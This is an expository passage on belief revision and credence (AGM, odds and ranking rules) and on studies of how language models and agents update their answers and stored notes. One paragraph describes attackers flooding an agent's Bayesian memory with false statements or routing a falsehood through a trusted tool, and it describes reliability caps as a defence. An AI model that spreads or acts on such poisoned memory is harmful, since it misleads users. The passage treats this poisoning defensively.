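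Their alternative is the odds-threshold rule. With a limit of 2, an assistant using this rule rejects every answer less than half as likely as the most likely one. Suppose its credences are 0.45 for Monday, 0.35 for Tuesday and 0.20 for Wednesday. Monday is 2.25 times as likely as Wednesday but only 1.29 times as likely as Tuesday, so the assistant rejects Wednesday and accepts "Monday or Tuesday". When it learns "not Monday", Tuesday becomes the most likely answer but is only 1.75 times as likely as Wednesday. The assistant therefore restores Wednesday and accepts only "Tuesday or Wednesday", which the evidence already implies.

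The assistant can do this without consulting its credences again if it records which answers are more than twice as likely as which others. Here, Monday is more than twice as likely as Wednesday, and no other pair differs by that much. Once the evidence rules out Monday, no remaining answer is more than twice as likely as Wednesday. The record stays correct because conditionalization does not change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers that remain possible. For three answers, there are only 19 such records, while specifying the credences exactly could take infinitely many digits. Yoav Shoham proposed this form of revision in 1987. Unlike AGM's ordering, it allows two answers to be neither tied nor ranked one above the other. Lin and Kelly also prove a converse, that if a rule revises in Shoham's way, tracks conditionalization and meets the fourth condition above, it must compare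 odds, although the limit may differ from one pair of answers to another. They credit the acceptance rule to Levi, who had rejected it because he saw no justification for it in decision theory.

Tracking does not make acceptances calibrated. As shown earlier, the odds rule can accept improbable claims because it ignores the total probability of the rejected answers. A policy that tracks using this rule will accept the same improbable claims.

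### Adding up the likeliest answers

In *Belief Revision from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2023) propose a rule that avoids this fault. The reasoner adds up the probabilities of the answers, from most to least likely, until the total reaches the threshold, and then accepts that one of those answers is true. With a threshold of 0.75 and credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the reasoner accepts "Monday or Tuesday". After learning "not Monday", the reasoner needs both remaining days to reach the threshold and so, as under the odds rule, accepts neither one on its own. Every claim accepted under this rule has a probability of at least the threshold.

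Goodman and Salow illustrate their rule with someone who flips a fair coin until it lands heads. At a threshold of 0.99, the reasoner accepts that this will happen within seven flips, which has a probability of 127/128. If the first flip lands tails, the reasoner accepts only that heads will come by the eighth flip. Tails was compatible with everything the reasoner had accepted, so dropping the earlier claim violates Preservation, but Goodman and Salow think it is exactly right. Suppose instead that the reasoner leaves before the first flip and later hears that heads came within seven flips. It had already accepted this, but it can now also accept that heads came within six, which has a probability of 126/127. Under AGM, learning an already accepted claim changes nothing, but here it adds a new claim because hearing about the outcome gives the reasoner better evidence than its own guess did.

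The table shows which kinds of change each theory rules out.

| The reasoner learns | It never | AGM | Odds rule | Goodman and Salow | Lockean rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| something compatible with its list | drops a claim | true | false | false | false |
| something compatible with its list | reverses a claim | true | true for some evidence | true for some evidence | false |
| something already on its list | adds a claim | true | true | false | false |
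| something already on its list | drops a claim | true | true | true | false |
| something already on its list | reverses a claim | true | true | true | true above about 0.62 |

To reverse a claim is to go from accepting it to accepting its negation. "Some evidence" means evidence that changes the ratio between two answers only by ruling one of them out. The odds rule also needs this condition for tracking. Goodman and Salow give an example where the condition fails. You hold a deck that is ordinary with probability 0.2 and is otherwise one of 52 equally likely trick decks, each containing 52 copies of a single card. The ordinary deck is 13 times as likely as any one trick deck, so the odds rule with a limit of 3 accepts that the deck is ordinary. You then draw the seven of clubs. The trick deck of sevens of clubs is now four times as likely as the ordinary deck, so the rule accepts that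 you have that trick deck. The same would happen with any other card, so you know before drawing that you will reverse your claim. Your credence that the deck is ordinary stays at 0.2 after the draw.

A designer can restore the condition by dividing the possibilities finely enough that each piece of evidence does nothing except rule some of them out, but this can make the reasoner too sceptical. Before 100 flips of a fair coin, most people would accept that it will not land heads more than 90 times. To satisfy the condition while watching each flip, the reasoner has to treat every exact sequence of heads and tails as a separate possibility. These sequences are all equally likely, so a reasoner following either Goodman and Salow's rule or the odds rule accepts nothing about what will happen.

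### What a revision plan reveals

One can make any acceptance rule track by defining the revised list as whatever the rule accepts after conditionalization. Lin and Kelly consider this solution trivial because the reasoner has to look up its probabilities at each revision. They want a plan that one can describe without mentioning probabilities. Mierzewski (2025) looks for such a description of the plans that the stability rule produces.

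These plans contain a lot of information about probabilities. At a threshold of 0.75, an accepted claim must be more than three times as likely as its negation. If the assistant would accept "Monday" on learning that the day is Monday or Tuesday, its credence in Monday must be more than three times its credence in Tuesday. If it would accept "Monday" when Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are all possible, its credence in Monday must be more than three times its credence in the other two combined. Mierzewski proves which plans are consistent with at least one probability function. His main condition resembles one from the theory of comparative probability, which studies judgements that one event is more likely than another. Under that condition, several such judgements cannot all be correct if each possibility appears as often on the less likely side as on the more likely side. For example, Monday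 cannot be more likely than Tuesday, Tuesday more likely than Wednesday, and Wednesday more likely than Monday.

The probability functions that produce a given plan also form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is in the set too. This need not be true of the functions that produce a given list. Suppose one assistant has credences of 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13 in Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and another has 0.13, 0.74 and 0.13. Under the stability rule at 0.75, neither accepts anything informative, but their average, 0.435, 0.435 and 0.13, leads to accepting "Monday or Tuesday". This is not a counterexample for plans, because the two assistants have different plans. On learning "not Wednesday", one would accept Monday and the other Tuesday. Some Bayesians represent an imprecise opinion by a set of probability functions and require the set to be convex. Mierzewski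 suggests that they may find a plan a more acceptable representation of a reasoner's opinion than a list, though he adds that convex sets are easy to come by.

It is disputed whether such a plan is free of probability. A plausibility ordering of the possibilities can represent AGM's plans and Lin and Kelly's but not this one, and this plan's conditions look like restated laws of probability. On the other hand, one could treat the comparisons as basic judgements of plausibility and never mention numbers. Mierzewski points out that even a logic with explicit sums of probabilities has an interpretation in which adding means joining strings of symbols end to end. He doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between what is probabilistic and what isn't. An assistant could store one of these plans without storing any numbers, and an observer could still work out a range for each of the assistant's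 credences.

### A setting where AGM and Bayes' rule agree

*Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) applies AGM to bets instead of claims. An agent's state consists of the bets it would accept and, among these, the bets it finds desirable, which it would not also be willing to give away. When the agent learns that an event has happened, it becomes indifferent between any two bets that pay the same whenever that event happens. One can then ask whether this way of learning satisfies versions of the AGM postulates.

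All the postulates hold in two special cases, classical propositional logic and full conditional probabilities. The latter also specify what to think after an event of probability zero, and for them the learning rule coincides with Bayes' rule. This result does not conflict with Lin and Kelly's theorem, which is about turning credences below 1 into plain acceptance. In the newer framework, the state that the agent revises already fully describes its betting behaviour, so "compatible with the old beliefs" means compatible with all those bets rather than with a short list of probable claims.

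In general, the two postulates under which the agent simply adds compatible evidence can fail. Coussement and colleagues attribute this to dilation, in which learning something makes an opinion less precise. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the agent has no idea how likely an unrelated claim is to be true. The agent then learns that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. The probability of heads, which was exactly one half, now equals the probability of the claim, which could be anything.

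### Evidence that arrives in pieces

The examples so far had one decisive piece of evidence, but evidence often consists of many weak pieces. Suppose the assistant gives even odds that a museum opens on Mondays and accepts a claim only if its probability is above 0.95. It checks three independent websites, each of which is three times as likely to list Monday hours if the museum opens on Mondays as if it doesn't. All three list them.

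| Websites listing Monday hours | Odds | Credence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Withhold |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | Withhold |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | Withhold |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 0.964 | Accept |

An assistant that stores only its verdict never reaches the last row. It still withholds the claim after the first website, so its state is the same as before it looked. The second website, and any after it, would therefore have the same effect as the first.

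The assistant can solve this by storing the evidence. Suppose a website lists Monday hours with probability 0.75 if the museum opens on Mondays and 0.25 if it does not. The museum is either open or closed on Mondays, and each of three websites either lists Monday hours or does not, so there are 16 combinations. "Open, and all three list Monday hours" is 27 times as likely as "closed, and all three list Monday hours". A credence of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so an assistant that uses the odds rule with a limit of 19 rejects the second combination at the start and therefore accepts "if all three websites list Monday hours, the museum opens on Mondays". It adds each website's hours to its list of accepted claims, and after the third it can deduce that the museum opens on Mondays. The assistant never updates a number, but the designer has to foresee every source, and 20 websites would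 produce over two million combinations.

The other solution is to keep a running total, which is a graded measure of confidence but not a probability. In this example, a website is three times as likely to omit Monday hours if the museum is closed on Mondays as if it is open. The assistant can therefore add one point for each website that lists Monday hours, subtract one for each that doesn't, and accept the claim at three points.

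### Ranking theory

Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking theory, a general theory of such grades, in the 1980s. In *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2007), he argues that AGM fails when a reasoner has to revise more than once. AGM starts from a list and an ordering but returns only a list, so the reasoner has no ordering for the next revision. Ranking theory avoids this problem because it starts from ranks and returns new ones that the reasoner can use for the next revision.

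A rank measures how firmly a reasoner disbelieves a possibility, starting at 0 for no disbelief. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the ranks of A and B, and at least one possibility always has rank 0. The reasoner believes a claim if its negation has a rank above 0. The rank of B given A is the rank of "A and B" minus the rank of A, just as a conditional probability is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A.

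To update on new evidence A with firmness x, the reasoner lowers all the ranks within A equally until the lowest is 0, and shifts all the ranks outside A equally until the lowest is x. *Belief Revision II* (2013) notes that this mirrors Jeffrey conditionalization, a version of Bayesian updating for uncertain evidence. Suppose the assistant starts with ranks of 0, 1 and 3 for the three possible closing days. One visitor reports that the museum is open on Mondays, and another later reports that it is open on Tuesdays. The table shows what happens if the assistant treats the first report as weak or as strong.

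| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 3 | Monday |
| "Not Monday", firmness 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Tuesday |
| Then "not Tuesday", firmness 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Monday |
| "Not Monday", firmness 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Tuesday |
| Then "not Tuesday", firmness 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wednesday |

The assistant believes "Tuesday" after the first report in both cases, but after the second it returns to "Monday" in one case and changes to "Wednesday" in the other. The rule works for any number of reports, but someone has to decide how firm each report is.

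Spohn argues that ranks are not arbitrary numbers, because one can measure them by observing how a reasoner gives up beliefs (contraction). A single contraction shows only which of two claims the reasoner gives up more readily, so it orders the claims without measuring the gaps between their ranks. Sequences of contractions also show whether one claim counts as a reason for another, and from this one can work out the relative sizes of the gaps. The ranks are then fixed except for the choice of unit, as with lengths in feet or metres. A reasoner's behaviour can therefore reveal its ranks without any bets, just as its choices at different thresholds can reveal its credences.

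In the three-website example, each website that lists Monday hours can raise the rank of "closed on Mondays" by 1. After the first website, Spohn's reasoner would believe the museum opens on Mondays, because any rank above 0 is enough. To match a threshold of 0.95, the assistant has to wait until the rank reaches 3.

Ranks are less suitable when small risks add up. Suppose the assistant checks 100 museums in this way, and "closed on Mondays" reaches rank 3 for each. The rank of "at least one of them is closed on Mondays" is the lowest of the 100 ranks, which is also 3. The assistant therefore believes that all 100 are open on Mondays as firmly as it believes that any one of them is. Each museum has a 0.964 probability of being open, but if the museums are independent, the probability that all 100 are open is only about 0.03. Ranking theory provides consistency, closure and repeated revision,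 but an assistant that accepts combined claims by their rank can be badly miscalibrated.

### The cost of computing exactly

If a program can list all the possibilities, revising an ordering and updating credences take about the same amount of computation. Either way, the program goes through the list once and deletes what the evidence rules out. It then finds the most plausible remaining possibilities or, if it is updating credences, divides the remaining credences by their sum. With 100 yes-or-no claims, there are too many combinations to list, so an AGM program would store a set of sentences and a priority order, and a Bayesian program would store a network showing which claims depend directly on which others.

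Exact AGM revision is computationally hard in this form. The program must first check whether the new claim contradicts the old list. This is the satisfiability problem, and every known method for solving it can take time that grows exponentially with the number of claims. If there is a contradiction, there can also be a huge number of ways to resolve it. Suppose the evidence shows that one of two stored claims is false for each of 30 museums. There are then 2³⁰ (about a billion) ways to choose which claims to drop. If none has priority, the revised list contains only what follows under every choice.

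Exact Bayesian inference is at least as hard as revising accepted claims in the worst case, because it requires adding up probabilities as well as searching. If 100 claims are independent and each has a probability of one half, the probability of a complicated statement about them is the number of combinations of truth values that make it true, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. A program that can count those combinations can also tell whether there are any, which solves the satisfiability problem. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that exact counting is enough to solve a much wider class of problems, including revision problems like the one about the 30 museums. Most computer scientists believe the reverse does not hold.

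Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to problems with a simple structure. If websites are independent, a Bayesian program needs only one multiplication per website, while a plan that covers every combination of 20 websites has to rank two million possibilities. A program can check a list for consistency in time proportional to the list's length if the list contains only facts and simple if-then rules.

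The rank of a claim depends only on the least disbelieved combination in which it is true, so a program has to find that one combination instead of adding up all of them. This can still require a long search. Ignoring the other combinations also makes calibration worse, because ranking theory then treats 100 small risks as if they were one.

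## How language models change their answers

A language model has no written rule for revising its answers, so researchers have to work out from its behaviour whether it updates by degrees or commits to an answer and later switches. They also need to know where a mistake comes from. Take the assistant whose credence that the museum opens on Mondays should fall from 0.8 to 0.25 when a visitor reports a locked door. If it books a visit anyway, there are three possible faults:

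- Its initial credence was poor. It started at 0.99 without good evidence, and a correct update left it at 0.89.
- Its update was poor. It started at 0.8 and fell only to 0.78.
- Its decision ignored its credence. It reached 0.25 and booked regardless.

An observer who sees only the booking cannot tell these apart.

### Advice from another model

Before the abstention experiments described earlier, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt then gave Gemma advice supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The researchers made up this advice, so they could choose whether it gave the same answer as Gemma, the opposite answer or none. In half of the conditions, the second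 prompt also showed Gemma its first answer. The table gives the share of answers that Gemma changed.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Same | near 0% | 0% |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, even without advice. Given no new information, its confidence was on average 0.21 higher than Bayes' rule allows, compared with 0.001 when the answer was hidden. Gemma's resistance to changing its answer disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. Gemma was not simply copying the answer it saw. When the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one on an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, it changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time.

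*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six more recent open models. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence improved calibration.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. With its answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. Suppose the model has confidence p in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees. The odds on the first answer become

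p × (1 − a) to (1 − p) × a

so the first answer remains the better one exactly when p is above a. Kumaran and colleagues measured the confidence at which Gemma changed its answer half the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma switches half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma often changed its answer to agree with an adviser who was right half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than chance.

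Gemma nearly always changed its answer when its confidence was below the value in the last column, and rarely did when it was above. This abrupt switch could come from a system that commits to an answer and then flips, but it is also compatible with graded updating, since a Bayesian's choices would switch even more abruptly, exactly at p = a, while its credence moved smoothly. The better evidence for graded updating is that Gemma's initial confidence predicted whether it would change its answer, and that it needed more confidence to keep its answer against a more accurate adviser. Gemma seems to use a graded quantity but move it too far.

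The experiment can detect poor updates well because it compares the model's final confidence with the value Bayes' rule gives from its initial confidence. It can also test whether that initial confidence matches the model's accuracy. It can hardly detect decisions that ignore confidence, because the researchers read the confidence from the same probabilities that produced the answer.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview was also biased toward keeping answers it could see, but OpenAI does not reveal the probabilities needed for the comparison with Bayes' rule. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

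Debates can reveal overconfidence without an answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 three-round policy debates and privately rate their chance of winning after each round. Only one side can win, so if the two sides' ratings sum to more than 100%, at least one debater is overconfident. The ratings do not show which one, or whether its rating started too high or it gave too little weight to its opponent's arguments.

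### Learning a traveller's preferences

Combining several observations is harder than updating on a single piece of advice. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended flights to a user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred.

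A program called the Bayesian Assistant solves the same task exactly. Each of the four preferences can take five values, from −1 to 1, so there are at most 625 combinations, and the program keeps a probability for each. If users always pick the flight they like best, each choice rules out the combinations under which another flight would have been better, and the program rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

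Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the flights users preferred and another on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong ones. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared these copies of Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024. Without this training, the model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about a third of the time, which is chance. The copy trained on users' preferred flights agreed 69% of the time, and the copy trained on the Assistant's recommendations 84%. The second copy probably agreed more often because the Assistant's recommendations follow from evidence the model has seen, whereas users' choices in early rounds depend on preferences that nobody could yet infer.

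The Bayesian-trained copy also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy. The order of the evidence would usually affect a system that kept only its current favourite, as in the example of the three websites. But these models had the whole conversation as input, so they could reweigh all the evidence each round without needing to carry a credence forward.

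Tsvilodub and colleagues then tried to separate beliefs from decisions. They trained linear functions to read the user's likely preferences from a model's internal activity, and had a program choose the best flight given those preferences. The Bayesian-trained copy did about as well as the program did with the same beliefs. The program did better than the answer-trained copy, so that copy held information about the user that it did not use in its recommendations. Transferring beliefs from the Bayesian-trained copy into the answer-trained copy improved its choices, but not to the Bayesian-trained copy's level. The answer-trained copy thus had both poorer beliefs and a poorer way of acting on them.

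This design can in principle expose all three faults, because it estimates the model's belief before and after an observation, as well as its choice. But it assumes that the linear functions find what the model actually uses. There is some reason to doubt this, since a closer match between a model's decoded beliefs and the Assistant's did not predict a closer match between their choices.

### Predictable updates

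A Bayesian cannot predict which way its own credence will move. In the museum example, the assistant expects a visitor's report with probability 0.16, and the report would lower its credence from 0.8 to 0.25. If no report arrives, its credence rises to 0.76/0.84, or about 0.905. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the present credence:

0.16 × 0.25 + 0.84 × 0.905 = 0.80

If the assistant expected to end up higher than 0.8, it should already be higher. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

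He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported the claim at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line to the ratings:

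change in view = M × starting view + constant

For a Bayesian with well-calibrated starting views, M should be about 0. It was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so the models tended to move further towards whatever they had favoured at the start. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.037, a model that starts at 0.7 moves about 0.015 further upwards in one step of reasoning than a model that starts at 0.3. This difference is small but can add up over a long chain. Telling the models to think critically barely helped. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, M did not differ significantly from 0 in any setting.

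On forecasting questions, values of M further from 0 went with worse Brier scores. This is consistent with the model committing early and then using its reasoning to argue for its initial view. But a positive M can also come from poor starting credences. Suppose a model gives 60% to claims of which 80% are true, and 40% to claims of which 20% are true. It then learns the truth about each claim and moves to 100% or 0%. Its credences now average 80% in the first group and 20% in the second. The model responded perfectly to the evidence, but both shifts were predictable because its initial credences were too close to 50%.

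The test therefore detects a fault in the credence or the update but cannot distinguish between them, and it does not examine decisions. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to explain the result, because a starting rating that is too high makes the next change look too low, which pushes M down.

### When to announce a discovery

The studies described so far did not penalize models for wrong answers. In February 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a benchmark based on Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which players discover a secret rule such as "only red cards". On each turn the model plays a card and learns whether the rule allows it. It also states its best guess at the rule, its confidence in that guess from 0 to 10, and whether it wants to submit it officially. The game resembles Popper's account of science, except that the player also reports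 a probability.

A round lasts up to 30 turns. The player loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong submission. Compared with waiting a turn, submitting a guess now gains one point if it is right and loses two if it is wrong, so the player would need to be at least two-thirds confident to submit. The true threshold is slightly lower, because the player also learns something from a rejected guess.

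Fifteen model configurations played 78 rounds each. All of them were overconfident overall, and guesses made with 80% confidence were often right only about 20% of the time. A few difficult rules could account for much of this. Suppose a model's first guess, made at 80%, is right in five rounds, while in five others it makes four wrong guesses in a row at 80%. Only five of its 25 guesses are right, or 20%. In that case, the model's worst fault is that it didn't lower its confidence in its fourth guess after three failures.

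The benchmark shows that a model can state well-calibrated confidence but make poor decisions, and vice versa. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was the best calibrated and found the rule in 97% of rounds, but came fifth. It submitted a wrong guess about once in eight rounds, and after finding the right rule it waited an average of 4.6 turns to submit it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in its low-effort setting, was overconfident but submitted only a third of the guesses to which it gave 90% confidence. This stricter threshold compensated for its inflated confidence, and it lost fewer points through bad timing than almost any other model.

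Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest scores, 17.3 and 17.0. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested. Hugging Face had no human players for comparison. The benchmark can detect poor credences and poor decisions, but it doesn't calculate how much each card should have changed the model's confidence. The analysis also didn't cover whether models chose cards that could refute their current idea.

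### Notes between sessions

A model can reread the evidence within one conversation, but an agent that works over many sessions usually cannot, and relies on stored notes. Most such systems store plain statements, which makes their notes a list of accepted claims. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error can then sustain itself. An agent whose requests to an online service time out records that the service has failed. It then stops using the service, so it never sees the evidence that the fault was temporary.

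Their system, BeliefMem, stores several rival conclusions, each with a number from 0 to 1. When new evidence supports a conclusion, the number becomes

1 − (1 − old number) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

with a maximum of 0.99. Evidence of strength 0.6 raises 0.70 to 0.88. Evidence for a rival conclusion resets the number to 0.25, wherever it stood before. BeliefMem therefore accepts by degrees and retreats in a single step. Bayes' rule would preserve the difference in earlier support: the visitor's report about the locked door would take a credence of 0.70 to 0.16, but one of 0.95 only to 0.61. The numbers for rival conclusions need not sum to 1, and Liao and colleagues do not present them as calibrated probabilities.

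Researchers tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. With the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, an agent using BeliefMem completed 59% of tasks, compared with 54% for the best rival memory system and 22% for no memory. When the researchers replaced BeliefMem's graded entries with single conclusions, success fell to 29%. That drop probably exaggerates how much the grades contribute, because four of the six rival systems, which also store single conclusions, did better than 29%.

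Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, ran a cleaner comparison by changing only the update rule. His system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer, and updates it by Bayes' rule. On part of LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, Nous did no better than a version that simply kept the latest value. The simple version scored higher on one measure (72.5 to 69.6), and Nous scored higher on the other (36.8 to 36.3). The conversations rarely contained contradictions, and Nous treated every statement as equally reliable, so it had few differences in evidence to weigh.

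Singh then had a model estimate the reliability of each statement from its wording, giving "confirmed" more weight than "I think". He wrote 60 test cases in which statements conflict or go out of date. In most, confident statements tend to be true, but in one group the speaker states a falsehood confidently and the truth hesitantly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Ordinary cases | Firmly stated falsehoods |
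|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with reliabilities | 100 | 0 |
| Keep the latest value | 67 | 42 |
| Keep the most frequent value | 46 | 50 |
| Have a model reread every statement | 90 | 17 |

Grading helped when the agent had to weigh sources of unequal quality and could tell which were better. Anyone who can write to the agent can fake signs of quality, so Singh also capped each statement's reliability according to its source. In a simulation, 50 false statements from a source capped at 0.2 then failed to overturn four trusted ones. If only two values are possible, a source with reliability 0.2 is wrong four times in five, so its statements count against what they assert. The protection fails just above 0.5 because Nous treats repeated statements as independent, so 50 statements at 0.55 multiply the odds of what they assert by more than 20,000.

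The cap also blocked true corrections. When these came from a source capped at 0.3, accuracy on the conflicting cases fell from 100% to 54%. An attacker could defeat the cap by passing a falsehood through a tool the agent trusted. To prevent that, the system would have to trace each statement to its original source, and Singh did not build a way to do this.

### Remembering why

A confidence number does not record the reasons behind it. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) objects that when the number drops, the system cannot reconstruct why. Suppose the assistant notes that the museum opens on Mondays and, separately, that Monday is the best day for a walking tour, without recording that the second note depends on the first. If the museum changes its hours, correcting the first note leaves the second unchanged.

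Several systems from 2026 record these connections. *PACMI* (2026) adapts truth maintenance, an older AI technique that withdraws a conclusion when one of its premises fails. A language model working within fixed constraints judges whether new evidence bears on an old note. StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), keeps older statements and their sources. It also distinguishes a lasting change from a temporary exception, so a holiday closure need not erase the normal hours. Kumiho applies the AGM postulates to a graph of memories, according to *Closing the Feedback Loop*.

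*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tests an agent that writes down what each verdict depends on and consults that record before reusing the verdict. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as checking everything again and took 37% fewer checks. Recording reasons produced this saving without any need for probabilities, but it protects only the verdicts whose reasons the agent wrote down.

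In *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), the agent stores a source and a confidence with every item, and abstains if it cannot cite support for an answer. An agent that keeps both can use the confidence to make decisions at different stakes, and the source to find which notes to reconsider when something turns out to be false.

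## Whether belief reduces to credence, credence to belief, or neither

An agent can store a degree of confidence next to each claim in its notes. Philosophers disagree about whether people likewise have two kinds of attitude, outright belief and credence, or only one. Some think credences are basic, and that believing a claim is just having a high enough credence in it. Others think outright beliefs are basic, and that a credence is a belief about a probability. Dualists think people have both and that neither reduces to the other. The dispute bears on calibration because, if every credence is an outright belief, a reasoner that only accepts and revises claims can have credences too.

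### Belief as a best guess

In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst treats credence as more basic than belief, and forming a belief as a bet on the truth. If a true belief gains 1 unit of accuracy, a false one loses L, and suspending judgement gains nothing, then someone who wants to maximize expected accuracy should believe a claim when their credence in it is above L / (1 + L). For example, if a false belief loses 2 units, the threshold is two-thirds. The formula is the same as the earlier one for when to answer a question, with accuracy in place of money.

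Dorst lets the loss vary with the question under discussion. Suppose Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people have one each. Dorst would say "I think Steve will" if asked who will win, but "lose" if asked whether Steve will win or lose. His explanation is that "who will win?" has to be answered with a name, so a wrong name is penalized less than usual. If the loss falls from 2 to 0.923, the threshold drops to just under 0.48, and "Steve will win" meets it. If Steve had only five tickets and everyone else had one, the loss would have to fall to about 0.005, and the natural reply is "I have no idea". On this account, a person's beliefs are their best guesses, given what matters in the context.

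Dorst argues that belief reduces to credence by imagining a philosopher who claims to have discovered "thredence", an attitude that people have towards a claim exactly when their credence in it is between 0.3 and 0.4. Nobody needs thredence to explain what people do, since their credences already explain it. Dorst thinks the same is true of belief. If credences and context determine what a rational person believes, then belief is not a further attitude.

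The main objection is that belief plays roles that a best guess can't. Someone who believes that the museum is open rules out its being shut, and uses "the museum is open" as a premise in planning the day. Nobody treats "Steve will win" that way with a credence of 0.48. Dorst agrees, but says that being sure is what plays these roles, and he identifies being sure with having a credence of 1 in the context. He argues from ordinary speech that "believe" is weaker than philosophers suppose. It sounds wrong to say "Tim thinks the dog is outside, but he doesn't believe she is", and people say they think something on quite modest evidence.

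If Dorst is right, acceptance (treating a claim as true) is closer to what he calls being sure than to what he calls belief, so the reduction is overconfident in the same way as Clarke's view that belief is credence 1 in a context. Best guesses have a different problem, because guesses like "Steve will win" come true 48% of the time. An evaluator who graded all of a person's beliefs at a single threshold would therefore find them badly calibrated, even if the credences behind them were perfect.

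Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, doubts that there is an ungraded state of belief to reduce. He compares belief with desire. People want some things more than others, and decision theorists represent the strength of each desire by a number. Asking how these graded desires relate to ungraded ones would be odd, because every desire has some strength. Only the word "desire" is ungraded, and one can ask when it applies. Schwarz suspects that belief is the same, and says that we at least can't assume otherwise. Even if he is right about minds, a designer can build an ungraded state, because a claim is either in a database of accepted claims or not.

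### Putting the degree into the claim

Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, reduce credence to belief. On their view, someone with a credence of 0.8 that the museum opens on Mondays simply believes that the probability of its opening is 0.8, whereas on the usual Bayesian view that person has an attitude of strength 0.8 towards the claim that it opens. They mean evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. Once the fair coin has landed, the objective chance of heads on the next toss is 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is one half for anyone who hasn't seen the result.

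One argument for reducing credence to belief is based on assertion. A person who says that rain is very likely doesn't assert anything more strongly than a person who says that rain is unlikely. The degree of likelihood is part of what each person asserts. If we can believe what other people tell us, that degree must also be part of what we believe.

When a language model writes "80%", the degree is part of the content, and the model either produces that text or doesn't. The list-keeping assistant can likewise accept "the probability that the museum opens on Mondays is 0.8" outright, and replace it with another statement when evidence arrives. It can also accept "if a visitor reports a locked door, the probability is 0.25" and apply that when a report comes in. It can therefore express any credence, conditional or unconditional, without accepting anything on its list to a degree. But it still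 has to store numbers and follow the laws of probability when it combines them.

Buchanan and Dogramaci think their view explains why we should follow the laws of probability. On their view, giving rain a higher probability than "rain or snow" is irrational in the same way as believing a contradiction, because the two probability statements can't both be true. The Bayesian arguments for the same conclusion rely on bets or accuracy scores.

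Statements about probability don't always obey ordinary logic, however. Suppose the assistant accepts that the probability is 0.8 and that it is 0.25 if a visitor reports a locked door. By ordinary logic, it could deduce that no visitor will report a locked door, since a report would make the probability 0.25 and it is 0.8. Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a similar puzzle. If a family has two children and at least one is a girl, the probability that both are girls is one third. Yet the probability is one half if the older child is a girl, and also if the younger one is, so reasoning by cases gives one half. They accept that such sentences break classical rules, and point out that everyone who uses them has this problem.

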